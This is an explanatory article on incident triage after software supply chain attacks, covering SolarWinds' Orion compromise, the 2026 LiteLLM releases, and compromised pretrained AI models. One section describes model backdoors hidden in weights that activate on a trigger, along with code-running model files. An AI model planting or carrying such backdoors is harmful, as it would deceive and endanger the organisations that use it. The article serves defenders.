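# Incident triage for users of compromised AI models and software libraries

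## What has to be sorted after a tampered release, and into which groups

Incident triage is the work of deciding how much response each affected system needs. It becomes a large job when the fault lies in something many organisations share, such as a free software library or a pretrained AI model. A tampered release is a version of such a library or model that an attacker altered before users received it. Every organisation that uses the release has to sort its machines and products into three groups: those that can take an update and carry on, those that need a clean rebuild, and those it should treat as already under the attacker's control. Such attacks are a form of supply chain compromise, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, defines as manipulating a product or its delivery before the customer gets it.

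Most organisations run a lot of code they did not write. Developers share reusable code in packages, which they download from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Hugging Face does a similar job for AI models. A developer may ask for only a handful of packages, but those need others, called indirect dependencies, which the developer may never have heard of. A program called a package manager fetches them all. In August 2026 an attacker took over the account behind keyv, a library for storing temporary data. Few of the victims had chosen keyv themselves. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) traced the usual route by which it reached people: the code-checking tool eslint needs file-entry-cache, which needs flat-cache, which needs keyv.

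Pinning can protect a project from surprise updates by recording the exact version of every package, usually in a lockfile. Without a lockfile, the package manager normally takes the newest version that fits the project's requirements. Pinning works only until someone updates the lockfile, and automated tools often do this. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* (2026) summarises research by the security firm ReversingLabs, which found that during 2025, tools built to keep projects current routinely pulled in malicious updates and proposed them to otherwise unrelated projects.

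Much of this installing happens on automated build systems, which fetch packages, assemble a product, test it and often publish it. To do this, they hold passwords, keys and tokens for code repositories, cloud accounts and registries. Developers' laptops hold many of the same credentials. Malicious code that runs on either can use them to act in the company's name, including by publishing more tampered packages to the company's users.

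### Tampering and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The code-hosting company GitHub (2022) notes that mistakes are the most common cause. The flaw does no damage until an attacker exploits it in a user's system, so a user who patches before then has nothing else to repair.

A tampered release already contains the attacker's code when users download it. Sonatype, a firm that tracks malicious packages, found that such code commonly ran during installation in 2025, before anyone had started the application. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) reported that a single download was enough for an attack. By the time a fixed version exists, the attacker may already have stolen tokens, and installing the fix does not revoke them.

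Maintainers of public databases therefore treat vulnerabilities and malware differently. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry non-profit, runs a database of malicious packages. Its rules exclude vulnerability reports and define a malicious package largely as one whose installation or use would call for some sort of incident response (OpenSSF, 2023). At GitHub, curators check reviewed vulnerability notices before publication, but malware notices go out without human review. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that a queue measured in days would favour the attacker. Publishing quickly sacrifices some accuracy, and OpenSSF keeps a folder of reports it has had to withdraw. A malware notice is therefore a good reason to start triage, but not enough to conclude it.

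### How much of this there is

Counts of malicious packages have risen steeply, but estimates of the increase vary widely by source. Google's *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, July 2026) cites OpenSSF figures showing a 1,444% increase from 2024 to 2025. ReversingLabs (2026) reported a 73% increase in its own detections for 2025, but falls of 43% on PyPI and 60% on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, as both strengthened their security. Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*). Nearly 89% of that year's packages appeared in the last quarter, and Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* attributes most of the surge to one automated campaign. The next quarter's count was 21,764, according to the headline of Crowdfund Insider's *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source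 Malware Packages in Q1* (2026). Sonatype's running total had passed 1.8 million by the end of June 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*.

Totals that swing like this are a poor guide to how many users need sorting. A study by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 through October 2026 is more useful, and EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* gives the main results. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the download exposure. Attackers had created the rest themselves, and hardly anyone downloaded those. (The download figures are monthly snapshots, so they measure how popular a package was, not how many people fetched the bad version.) Monthly counts of malicious packages varied fifteenfold, but the rate was steady when the researchers counted each campaign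 as one actor. Outside three large waves, they found only a few hijacked packages a month. Serious cases are fairly rare, but each one can affect a very large number of organisations at once. In March 2026 an attacker published tampered versions of axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week. They stayed on npm for less than three hours, but Google was still supporting affected customers in at least 13 countries, as Vanderlee and Carrera report.

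### What "compromised model" can mean

A pretrained model is a set of files, and people use the phrase "compromised model" for three quite different faults in it.

Many models come with loader code, which is ordinary program code for loading or running the model. An attacker can put malware in it, as in any package. A model file can also be dangerous on its own, because some file formats run code when a program opens them. Finally, someone may have altered the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Altered weights can contain a model backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, occurs. Without the trigger, the model may behave normally.

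Security agencies from several countries, including the US National Security Agency, issued joint guidance on AI supply chains that also separates these faults. Its list of threats to models includes serialization attacks (the agencies' term for abuse of the file format), poisoning, hidden backdoors, and malware embedded in weights or metadata, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. Malware stored among the weights is still a program that something has to unpack and run, so it belongs with the code faults. New Zealand's cyber security agency lists models and AI software as separate parts of the supply chain on its page for the guidance (NCSC-NZ, 2026).

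Loader code and code-running files attack the computer. They can steal credentials, and they tend to leave indicators of compromise, which are traces showing that malicious code was present or ran, such as a file name, a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) or a network address. A backdoor in the weights works through the model's outputs, so it may leave no such trace, and whether a test can find it is a hard question. Rebuilding the computer removes malware, but the backdoor returns if the team loads the same weights again. The fault may also have spread to derived models, which are made from an existing model by further training, merging or compression and often carry a different name. The industry framework in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* has responders ask whether to roll back to a previous version of the model. That helps only if the earlier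 version is a known-good copy, meaning that somebody has checked its origin and contents against a source the attacker could not alter.

### Four questions

Triage sorts users by whether they received the tampered release, whether it ran, what it could access, and whether it could have left anything behind.

Whether a user received a tampered release can be determined mostly from records and the exposure window, the period in which the user could have received it. On 8 September 2025 an attacker published a tampered version, 4.4.2, of an npm package called debug. A developer kit for the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet depends on that package, and GitLab's notice for the kit, *GHSA-qj3p-xc97-xw74* (2025), gives the window as 13:00 to 15:30 UTC. The notice covers only developers of browser applications who, during that window, installed the kit for the first time, installed it without a lockfile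 or updated their lockfile to the bad version, and who then deployed the result. A team that kept its old lockfile was safe. A window can stay open after the registry removes the release, because a company's private mirror may keep serving a stored copy. Some windows are also far longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023.

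Whether the code ran depends on how the attacker meant to start it. The keyv release ran a script at installation, so a team needs to know who installed the package. It also needs to know who opened a copy of keyv's source repository, because the attacker had planted settings files there that started the malware when someone opened the folder in a code editor or with an AI coding agent. Marinho points out that this could include the engineer investigating the incident. Since July 2026, npm version 12 has blocked installation scripts by default, so the npm version on each machine helps show whether the installation script ran, but not whether opening the folder started the malware.

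To assess reach, responders start with the credentials on the machine. SANS, a security training institute, gives the example of a compromised system that held keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which puts the organisation's whole AWS environment in scope. Responders count everything the code could have read, because they often cannot establish what it did read.

Responders use the last question to find cases where removing the package is not enough. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a set of 19 malicious npm packages with names resembling popular ones. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reported that the malware stole some credentials at once and then, on ordinary machines, waited 48 to 96 hours before searching again more deeply. It also installed a Git hook, a small script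 that can fetch or run the malware again whenever the developer works on code. A machine that looks clean on the first day could therefore still be searched days later. Responders also have to look for follow-on activity, meaning anything an attacker does after the first malicious code has run, such as moving to other systems. A lack of visible activity is weak evidence that none occurred, since attackers sometimes spread code widely and pursue only selected victims, as MITRE ATT&CK notes.

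### The groups

The answers place each system in one of four groups. Systems that are "not exposed" need only a few precautions, and the other three groups are response tiers. Their names are working labels, not standard terms. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, for instance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA used three categories of its own.

| Group | Evidence required | Action |
|---|---|---|
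| Not exposed | Lockfiles, build logs and caches show that the tampered release never arrived | Block the release and keep the records |
| Patch and resume | The release arrived, but it did not run or could do no harm in that setting | Move to a safe version, clear stored copies and carry on |
| Reinstall | Tampered code or weights remain in an environment, product or model, and the evidence confines the damage to it | Delete the affected environment or model and rebuild from a known-good copy |
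| Assume compromised | Malicious code ran, or may have run, where it could reach credentials or change the machine | Isolate and rebuild the system, replace its credentials and search for follow-on activity |

The debug incident shows how one release can put users in different groups. Its malware tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments, but only inside a web browser. OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, reports that servers and command-line programs were unaffected, so they fit the patch and resume tier. Browser applications could still contain the malicious code in their finished files, so their owners had to rebuild those files from scratch. The two tiers differ less than the table suggests, because the entry's advice to delete installed packages and clear the package manager's cache applies to all users.

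GitHub's standard wording for malware, which appears in OSV's *MAL-2026-5259* (2026), a notice about another npm package, describes the top tier most clearly. Anyone who has the package installed should consider the computer "fully compromised" and replace every secret on it from a different computer. Removing the package does not guarantee that the malware is gone. Marinho likewise wants any machine where the code certainly ran to be rebuilt rather than just cleaned, because a list of known traces may be incomplete.

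GitLab's *GHSA-8mgj-vmr8-frr6* (2025) records that GitHub had used exactly the same paragraph about debug on the day of that attack. The narrower notice, with its exemption for servers, came a week later. A team that fully followed the first notice would have replaced credentials that were never in danger. That is a nuisance, but waiting a week would have been much worse if the malware had stolen credentials. It seems right to start systems in the top tier when credentials are within reach and nobody yet understands the code, and to move them down as the analysis comes in. The same caution applies when records are missing, because a company that cannot tell which version it installed cannot rule out exposure.

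The order of the work can matter too. Credential rotation, which means revoking passwords, keys and tokens that may have been stolen and issuing new ones, is normally urgent, and Marinho writes that doing it first had been correct in almost every such incident he had worked on. Rotating first was dangerous with the keyv malware because it left behind a small program that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked and, once the token failed, ran whatever commands the attacker had supplied. Nobody could know those commands in advance. For that case, he advises cutting the machine off from the network without switching it off, copying the evidence, removing the malware, and only then rotating credentials. During the delay, the attacker can keep using a stolen token until someone revokes it.

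## SolarWinds, 2020: three official categories of affected network

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. An attacker, later identified by the US government as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, had broken into SolarWinds' network by January 2019. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the attacker first put test code into Orion. In February 2020 it began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then shipped in several updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), the alert in which the agency set out its categories, reports that the file carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. Checking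 the signature would therefore not have revealed the malicious code.

The code lay dormant for about two weeks after installation. It then gathered information about the system and contacted an internet address that the attacker controlled, which security staff call beaconing. For victims the attacker chose to pursue, the reply to the beacon pointed Orion to a second address, from which the attacker could send commands. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update and that the attacker compromised fewer than 100. CISA's acting director, Wales (2021), called the first group "exposed" and the second "compromised" in his Senate testimony, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*. He counted nine federal agencies in the second group.

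### The test for each category

CISA categorised each network as a whole, and defined a network as all the machines that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion. A network could include most of an organisation's machines, because administrators commonly gave Orion privileged access to everything it monitored.

A network is in Category 1 if its owner can confirm forensically that it has never contained the malicious file. This includes networks that never used any of the five affected versions.

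In Category 2, the file is or was present, whether or not it beaconed to the first control address. The owner must have verified, through thorough monitoring and analysis, that there was no contact with a second address and no other sign of the attacker, such as forged sign-in tokens.

Category 3 is for networks that used an affected version and have evidence of follow-on activity, typically a beacon to the first address and then traffic to a second one. A beacon alone did not put a network in this category, because the attacker ignored most of the victims that sent one.

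A network could also be placed in Category 3 if its beacons suddenly stopped before 14 December 2020 and its own defenders had not blocked them. By 15 December, several companies had together redirected the first control address, which would have stopped the beacons everywhere, but that could not explain an earlier stop. A worrying possibility was that the attacker had already moved that victim to a different address.

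### What each category had to do

For Category 1, CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) recommends routine security practices: current antivirus software and security updates, strong passwords, and care with email attachments. Federal agencies that still ran Orion also had to update it.

Category 2 involved much more work. CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* required civilian federal agencies to examine memory, storage, network traffic and cloud accounts for signs of the attacker. Before putting Orion back into service, an agency had to tell CISA how it had established that the compromise went no further than Category 2. It then installed a new operating system and a fresh copy of Orion from trusted media, and changed every password and shared secret that the old installation had used. It also had to isolate its backups of the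 affected versions so that nobody restored the malicious file by accident. CISA advised continued monitoring afterward.

The new copy had to be at least version 2020.2.1 HF2 (HF stands for hotfix, a small corrective release). The NSA had examined that version and verified that the known malicious code was gone. This was probably as close to a known-good copy as customers could get, but CISA warned that some risk remained. The attacker had long had access to SolarWinds' build process and source code, and could well know of ordinary flaws in Orion that removing the backdoor would not fix.

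Agencies in Category 3 had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them. Agencies that were able to copy the contents of memory for investigators left the machines switched on. In May 2021 CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which gives instructions for removing the attacker in three phases.

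In the first phase, pre-eviction, an agency works out which systems trust one another and traces the credentials on the Orion server to the systems they opened. If it cannot confirm that all this activity was benign, it has to proceed as if the attacker held the most powerful administrator credentials on that server. In the eviction phase, it disconnects the network from the internet and follows a fixed sequence of steps, which include resetting the account behind Windows sign-in tickets twice, removing malware, rebuilding altered machines, replacing passwords and keys across the organisation, and cleaning up cloud accounts. In the post-eviction phase, senior leaders first decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect, and staff then watch for the attacker over the following weeks.

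CISA expected the network to be offline for three to five days. An agency could keep part of the network running only if it could identify every compromised machine and account and take those offline separately. The deadline was 16 July 2021, or 90 days after discovery if an agency found follow-on activity later.

Every Category 3 agency had to complete pre-eviction, the first of the three phases, but only those that found more attacker activity during it had to go on to eviction. GAO found that by August 2021, four agencies had completed pre-eviction and had either carried out or planned the eviction steps, with some deviations. Another four had completed pre-eviction and reported that they did not have to do more.

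### From disconnection to a conditional return

The rules for federal agencies changed four times in just over four months.

| Date | Orion versions without the backdoor | Orion versions with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | Disconnect everything from 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1 | Disconnect and do not rebuild |
| 18 December 2020 | Some older versions may return, unpatched, after a search for the attacker | Stay disconnected |
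| 30 December 2020 | Update to 2020.2.1 HF2 by the next day | Stay disconnected |
| 6 January 2021 | May run with tighter settings, at 2020.2.1 HF2 or later | Category 2 may rebuild after forensic analysis; Category 3 stays disconnected and consults CISA |
| 22 April 2021 | No change | Category 3 must complete the applicable eviction steps by 16 July |

The first order covered versions of Orion that turned out to be clean, and it told agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and to rebuild it. Wales testified that within 72 hours all agencies reporting an affected version had taken it offline. In January CISA withdrew the instruction about monitored machines for federal agencies, but it remained in the public alert for everyone else.

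For a while, CISA also gave the public and the agencies opposite advice about patches. In the first version of its alert, on 17 December, it told owners in Category 1 that they could "patch their systems and resume use". The next day's rules for agencies, preserved in CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020), let them reconnect some clean older versions but barred them from installing SolarWinds' patches while CISA assessed whether to relax the ban. This caution was understandable because the malware had arrived in an update, but it left agencies running software with known vulnerabilities until the end of the month.

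The tests became stricter too. In December a network qualified for Category 1 if the malicious file was absent, but by January its owner also had to confirm that the file had never been there. Category 3 originally covered networks that had contacted a second address or whose beacons had stopped without explanation, and CISA widened it to include networks with any evidence of follow-on activity.

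CISA closed the directive in January 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). The agency had decided that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

### Evidence that may not exist

An owner that could not easily show that it had never used an affected version needed old records to qualify for Category 1. A clean scan in December showed only that the file was absent then. An organisation might have installed an affected version in April and replaced it in the summer, and the directive still treated such a system as affected. Officials told GAO that some agencies held logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Counting back from 13 December, even a 180-day log began in mid-June, after the period in which customers could download the malicious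 updates. It might record later beaconing, but it would miss any installation made during that period. Version inventories or old backups could fill the gap if the organisation had kept them.

The line between Categories 2 and 3 depends even more on logs. An owner needs forensic analysis showing that nothing followed the beacon to place a network in Category 2, and evidence that something did to place it in Category 3. An owner with the malicious file but no logs has neither. The directive solved part of this problem by requiring an agency to assume a breach if it could neither do forensic analysis nor search for published indicators of compromise. But an agency that could do only the search had to assume a breach only if it found something. CISA described most of those indicators as "of limited utility" because the attacker concealed its activity so well. A search that found nothing hardly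 shows forensically that nothing followed the beacon, and the directive left unclear which category such a network belonged in, though Category 3 seems safer.

Even good logs might not have shown which category a network belonged in. Once inside, the attacker used real accounts and forged sign-in tokens that Microsoft's cloud services accepted as valid, so much of its activity looked ordinary. Some Microsoft 365 licences did not include logging of this kind of access, so the evidence a victim had could depend on which licence it had bought.

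Evidence from the edge of the network was sometimes better. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) explained that its monitoring of traffic entering and leaving federal networks missed the intrusions while they were under way. Once investigators knew what to look for, CISA used traffic-flow monitoring to identify potentially compromised agencies. The letter also describes victims whose firewalls blocked Orion's outgoing connections and who suffered no follow-on exploitation. A firewall log showing many such blocked connections would be strong evidence for Category 2.

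Of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's figures, 11 said they had enough data to understand what had happened in their cloud environments over the previous 180 days, and six said they did not. The rest could not answer, did not respond or considered the question inapplicable. Fourteen of the 23 reported no anomalous activity on their networks. GAO does not say whether any of the six were among them, but if an agency without enough data saw no anomalous activity, that is weak evidence that there was none. Twelve agencies gave GAO their lessons from this incident and from a separate attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and eight said gaps in their logs had kept them from responding quickly. CISA also reported that it needed more visibility into agencies' networks, according to HSToday. HSToday puts spending by CISA's parent department on the breach and related security work at $93 million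 in fiscal year 2022 alone.

A further limit of Category 1 is that it rules out only the tampered release, and the attacker may have entered a network another way. The attacker had entered some networks by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrator credentials, and some of those victims did not use Orion. Wales told the Senate that some Microsoft 365 victims were compromised before the Orion backdoor. CISA therefore warned organisations not to assume they were safe just because they had never used an affected version.

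### How the categories fit the response tiers

Category 1 corresponds to "not exposed". The "patch and resume" tier has no real counterpart, although its name is close to CISA's wording of 17 December. CISA was offering that option to owners who did not have the malicious file. Once the file had been present, Orion needed a full rebuild, even if a firewall had blocked every beacon. That seems reasonable for a program with such wide access.

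One version of Orion does fit the tier. CISA's alert lists version 2019.4 as "Tampered but not backdoored", and CISA let agencies treat that version as unaffected. But the alert's indicators also include the hash of the 2019.4 file, labeled with the backdoor's name. A team that searched by hash alone could have wrongly put a network in Category 2.

Category 2 is closest to the "reinstall" tier, but owners of these networks also had to replace the credentials Orion had used and keep looking for follow-on activity. Those steps normally belong to the "assume compromised" tier.

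The actions for Category 3 closely match those for "assume compromised", but the criteria for placing a network there are different. Malicious code ran on Orion servers that held powerful credentials, which would normally be enough for the top tier. By that standard, most recipients of the malicious update would have been in the top tier, although the attacker pursued very few of them. CISA could reasonably wait for evidence of follow-on activity because this backdoor mainly gave the attacker a way in. To use it, the attacker had to send commands over a connection that could leave a trace, and Category 2 owners were changing Orion's passwords in any case. Waiting would be unsafe with a credential stealer like the one planted in LiteLLM, an AI software library, in 2026, because the attacker gets the credentials as soon as the code runs and can use them from somewhere else.

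## LiteLLM, 2026: who ran the tampered library, and what they had to replace

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through a single interface, according to *Three's a Crowd* by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. Some developers build the library into their own programs. Others run it as a proxy, a server that handles AI requests for a whole team or company and holds the keys for all the AI services it connects to. Cloud credentials and database passwords are often on the same machine.

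In 2026 attackers twice published tampered versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. The two attacks reached users by different routes, so a company that correctly concluded it was unaffected in March could have reached the wrong conclusion by using the same reasoning in October.

### March: two lists of users

On 24 March an attacker uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. Five days earlier, a group known as TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, so that it stole credentials. BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM (and also goes by that name), ran Trivy in its automated build system. PyPI's *Incident Report* traces the two LiteLLM releases to a publishing token exposed in this way. With that token, the attacker could upload to PyPI without going through the company's release process.

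LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) has two lists, one of users who might be affected and one of users who were not. Both mention Docker images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run. The table paraphrases the lists and adds an explanation of each line.

| List | Line | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May be affected | Installed or upgraded LiteLLM with pip, Python's package manager, between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March | For part of that time, the newest version on PyPI was a tampered one |
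| May be affected | Installed it without pinning a version and received 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | Without a pin, pip normally takes the newest version |
| May be affected | Built a Docker image in that period with an unpinned install inside it | The image keeps the tampered copy, and anyone who starts it later runs that copy |
| May be affected | Used another package that fetched LiteLLM unpinned | AI agent frameworks and similar tools bring LiteLLM with them, so users may not know they have it |
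| Not affected | Used LiteLLM Cloud, the hosted service | Customers install nothing themselves and rely on the company's word that its servers were clean |
| Not affected | Used the official Docker image | The company had pinned the packages in it, so its build never fetched the tampered versions |
| Not affected | Had 1.82.6 or earlier and did not upgrade in that period | The attacker had not altered the earlier versions |
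| Not affected | Installed from the source code on GitHub | The malicious code was only in the PyPI packages |

According to LiteLLM, one matching line was enough to put a user on either list. That works for a single installation, but an organisation can match lines in both. A company might run the official Docker image on its servers while a developer installs the library on a laptop with pip. The servers are clear but the laptop may not be, so the company has to check the lists separately for each place where LiteLLM could have been installed.

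It is also easy to think a version is pinned when it isn't. Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, checked its own projects after the attack. Its *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that lockfiles had protected every project that used one, while projects that ran a plain install command were vulnerable. A requirement such as "1.79.2 or later" looks like a pin, but during the attack it installed the tampered version.

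### Malicious code in a startup file

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that both versions contained malicious code in the proxy part of the library, which ran when a program imported that part. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file, litellm_init.pth, as a second way to start the malware.

Whenever Python starts, it looks for files ending in .pth in the folder that holds installed packages. These files normally tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import command. Code on such a line therefore runs every time anyone starts Python in that environment, even if their program doesn't use LiteLLM. Many common tools, including pip, are written in Python, so starting them has the same effect.

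A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon investigated his frozen machine and found the file. According to the timeline from FutureSearch, which published his findings, the first suspected cause was a runaway loop in an AI coding tool. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so it could not exhaust a computer's memory in this way. The fact that a team's machines ran normally that day is therefore weak evidence that the team was unaffected.

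If a machine received 1.82.7 but no program on it ever imported the proxy code, the malware did not run, and the machine belongs in the "patch and resume" tier. PyPI reports that the malware ran on installation. That is roughly right for 1.82.8, because the malware would run the next time Python started, but it does not fit HiddenLayer's account of 1.82.7. Few teams keep records that could prove the proxy code was never imported, so it is safer to start from LiteLLM's advice that everyone who had installed or run either version should treat all credentials on the system as compromised.

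Once running, the malware collected passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attacker. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the malware could install a background service that kept checking for more programs to run. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, which manages containers (running copies of images) across a group of machines, by placing a container with special privileges on each machine. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed the service or those containers.

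### Why today's version number is not enough

The first check LiteLLM suggested was a pip command that shows only the currently installed version, so a laptop that received 1.82.8 at noon and a clean version the next morning would pass. Many build machines exist for only a few minutes and can't be checked afterward, but the attacker still has whatever credentials were on them. On a machine that still has 1.82.8, the check runs the malware again, because starting pip starts Python.

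Responders therefore need to know what was installed in the past. LiteLLM also asked users to check their build systems, Docker builds and deployment logs. It published two user-contributed scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two version numbers.

The scripts are useful, but a clean result can be wrong. By default they search the current day, so anyone running them after 24 March had to change the date. They also skip any log that GitHub has deleted or refuses access to, and may still finish by printing "No matches found". A team should check how many logs the script read before it counts a project as not exposed.

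### Four exposure windows

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the tampered versions were available. The advice to users and the scanning scripts used two further windows.

| Source | Window on 24 March (UTC) | Installs it would miss, judged by PyPI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's summary | 10:39, for "about 40 minutes" | Everything from about 11:19 to 13:11, nearly three quarters of the exposure |
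| PyPI's report | 2 hours 32 minutes, so 10:39 to about 13:11 | Later installs from a private mirror or another stored copy |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 10:39 to 16:00 | Installs from stored copies after 16:00 |
| Scanning scripts | 08:00 to 12:44 | Build jobs that started between 12:44 and 13:11, and later installs from stored copies |

PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI runs the registry and blocked the downloads itself. FutureSearch provides separate evidence against the shorter figure of 40 minutes, because the fresh copy its staff downloaded from PyPI at 11:58 contained the malicious file. The download counts are also too high for 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Even if every install fetched a bad version, that would make about 68,000 in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions.

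*When security scanners become the weapon*, from the security services company Integrity360, gives a different timeline, with the quarantine at 13:38 and the deletion at 15:27. The 16:00 limit in the advice to users comes from LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, which report that the company and PyPI had deleted the packages by then.

The window of 10:39 to 16:00 was a good choice for triage even though it was nearly three hours too long. Someone who installed LiteLLM at 15:00 would lose only a few minutes looking up a version number, whereas someone who installed it at noon and relied on the 40-minute figure would have left stolen credentials in use. But all four windows cover only installation, and the code could run later. A Docker image built at noon on 24 March might not have started until April.

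A "dependency cooldown", which PyPI recommends, can help to show that a machine was not exposed. It stops the package manager from installing any version published within a set period, such as the last three days. A machine that had this setting on throughout, with no exceptions, would not have installed the tampered packages in March or October. However, the setting also delays urgent fixes unless someone overrides it.

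### How many organisations

PyPI's figure of 119,000 counts downloads, which may differ widely from the number of machines that received the package. One company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times, while a private mirror may download it once and pass it on to hundreds of machines. The figure is most useful for showing how few users had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version. PyPI compared it with the normal download rate and worked out that 40–50% of installs were taking the newest version.

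Two security firms estimated the number of affected organisations five months later. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK estimated nearly 2,500 organisations. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that the attacker entered that company's systems, because the domain could have come from a supplier's password file, for instance.

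Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, wrote more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" these credentials, along with those of hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Corgea's *litellm 434000 cicd pipeline exposure august 2026* compares the August numbers with the confirmed malicious files, which are only the two versions. The 434,000 pipelines also number more than three times the downloads, so they can hardly each have fetched LiteLLM from PyPI. The finding still gives a company named in the archive good reason to check whether it ever replaced the credentials it had in March.

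### October: the official images

After March, BerriAI rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections, including signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. In the week of the second attack, the company had temporarily loosened that rule so two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers.

On 21 October an attacker used engineers' stolen accounts to start and approve a release. The altered release process took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. According to LiteLLM (2026), the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

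This time the attackers also tampered with the official Docker images. The PyPI package was available from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Users choose a Docker image by its tag, a label that the publisher can usually move from one image to another. From 11:46, four tags pointed to the bad image: v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* gives end times of 13:51 for GitHub's registry and 14:20 for Docker Hub. Customers who used the private enterprise registry were not affected. The company's notice put the compromise at "4:00 AM PST", and anyone who converted that literally would have started searching at 12:00 UTC, 21 minutes after the PyPI upload.

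Docker users need to identify which image actually ran by combining the time the container started with the image's digest, a hash of its exact contents. menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that the word "latest" in a deployment file is not enough to identify the image. A server set to fetch the newest image on restart could have picked up the bad one without anyone deciding to upgrade. Checking the source code would not have helped, because the official code for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean and the malicious files were only in the packages and images.

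Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The figure comes from PyPI download data, so it excludes people who fetched a Docker image.

The packages for Windows, macOS and Linux all contained startup files that led to credential theft and the loading of further code (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). The malware looked for cloud and developer credentials, saved browser logins, and the sign-in files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the AI service keys in the proxy's database. A second component checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of a server from which to download more code. The file was empty when researchers at the security firm Socket looked at it on 21 October,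 but the attacker could have filled it in later.

The attacker soon tried the stolen keys. Wiz saw someone testing AWS credentials and checking which AI models they could reach, apparently to run AI services at the victims' expense. Help Net Security says the testing began about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, while Martin counts the same interval from the upload to PyPI. By Martin's count, it began at around 16:10 UTC, less than three hours after PyPI removed the package. In a few environments the attacker also listed user accounts, permissions and access keys. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

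### What a signature could still prove

BerriAI had been signing its Docker images with a secret key since version 1.83.0, the first release after the March attack, and users could check the signatures with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the signer had access to the secret key and that nobody has changed the image since. As with SolarWinds' signed updates, it does not show that the contents are safe, and the signatures gave users no warning in October.

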